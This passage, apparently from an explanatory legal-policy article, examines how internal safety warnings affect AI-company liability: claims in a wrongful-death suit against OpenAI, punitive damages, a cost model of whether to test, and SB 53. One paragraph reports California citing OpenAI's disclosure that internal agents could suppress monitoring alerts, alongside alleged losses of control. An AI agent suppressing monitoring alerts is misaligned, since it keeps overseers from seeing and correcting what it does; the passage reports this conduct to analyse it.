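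An internal warning also matters more for some legal claims than for others. *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a wrongful-death complaint filed in California, combines several claims.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must broadly show | What an internal warning can add |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a defective design | The design was defective and caused the harm | Evidence that a safer design was possible; the company can be liable even if it knew nothing |
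| Failure to warn | The company did not warn users of a risk it knew or should have known about | Evidence that it knew |
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care | Evidence that it could foresee the harm |
| Unfair competition | The company's conduct was unlawful, unfair or deceptive | Evidence that its public statements differed from what staff believed |

California juries can also award punitive damages, on top of compensation, if a company consciously disregarded people's safety. An internal warning can be the most important evidence of that disregard. The plaintiff generally has to connect the misconduct to an officer, director or other senior manager, so it matters whether the warning reached one. This creates a bad incentive, because executives may be able to say truthfully that they never saw the advice against a release if a review head deleted it first.

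Courts also have yet to settle how product law applies to chatbots. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* reports that Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, framed the question as whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. A library is rarely liable for what its books say. Feldman expects a court to weigh an alleged defect against how fixing it would affect the product. A pre-release assessment that had already compared the two would be useful evidence for the side it favoured.

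Courts have long used such records against manufacturers. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. The jury had awarded $125 million, but the trial judge reduced it. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger, and the court found that Ford had weighed lives against profits instead of making cheap repairs. New Mexico also cited messages from safety staff in the case it won against Meta, though most of that case was not about chatbots.

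### Whether lawsuits lead to better assessments or fewer

A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to look for dangers and fix them, but also a reason not to write them down. A simple invented example shows when each reason is stronger.

Suppose a chatbot has a 20% chance of a serious flaw. If the company releases it with the flaw, it will pay $50 million in compensation, plus $100 million in punitive damages if its records show that it knew about the flaw. A test would cost almost nothing and would certainly find the flaw.

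| Choice | Average cost if the repair costs $5 million | Average cost if the repair costs $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Do not test | 20% × $50 million = $10 million | $10 million |
| Test, and repair any flaw | 20% × $5 million = $1 million | 20% × $60 million = $12 million |
| Test, and release anyway | 20% × $150 million = $30 million | $30 million |

A company saves money by testing for problems that are cheap to fix, but does better by not looking for those that are expensive to fix, perhaps because the repair would delay the product for months. Lawsuits alone could therefore lead companies to assess easily fixed problems carefully and say nothing about those that might stop a release.

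If the law requires the test, the company can no longer skip it, as in the first row. Repairing the flaw is then cheaper than releasing it, even at $60 million. A duty to assess and the threat of a lawsuit therefore work better together than either alone. But SB 53 requires assessments only of catastrophic risks. The GPT-4o cases are about harm to individual people, and the act does not stop a company from choosing not to assess that kind of harm.

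The example leaves out some of the pressure on companies to test. A company cannot defend itself against a negligence claim just by saying that it did not know about a risk, because a court can ask what a careful company would have discovered. Deliberately avoiding a test may also look reckless. Even without a test, employees may put their worries in writing, as Meta's case showed.

Still, jurors may punish a company for calculating risk at all. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave mock jurors invented cases about a dangerous product. They tended to be harsher on a company that had weighed the cost of safety against the lives at stake. The diving assessment, with its estimate of 0.05 serious injuries a year, could look callous in court even though it helped the company decide whether the chatbot needed better safeguards. A team that fears this may write "some risk of harm" instead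 of a number, which gives the executive less information.

Companies can also involve lawyers in a review, hoping attorney–client privilege will keep it out of court. Privilege protects requests for legal advice and the advice itself, but not the underlying facts. An ordinary safety test does not become privileged just because a lawyer received a copy. But if lawyers decide who may see the results, engineers may not learn what they need to fix.

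California's lawsuit shows that disclosure carries risks. The state cites OpenAI's public report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research on how more capable models become harder to supervise. Other companies could respond to the alleged gap between 80 incidents and 27 by publishing all their incidents, or by recording fewer. A legal duty to log every loss of control, even when nobody is injured, would make recording fewer much harder.

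There is little direct evidence of how lawsuits have changed what AI companies write. OpenAI published long accounts of Astra's tests and of the Hugging Face break-in while it faced several suits, so litigation has not stopped it from publishing. But outsiders cannot see whether its internal assessments have become more candid or more guarded. Investigators can see more because they can issue subpoenas, as Bonta's office did to OpenAI in September, and because SB 53 requires a company that redacts a published safety document to keep what it removed for five years.
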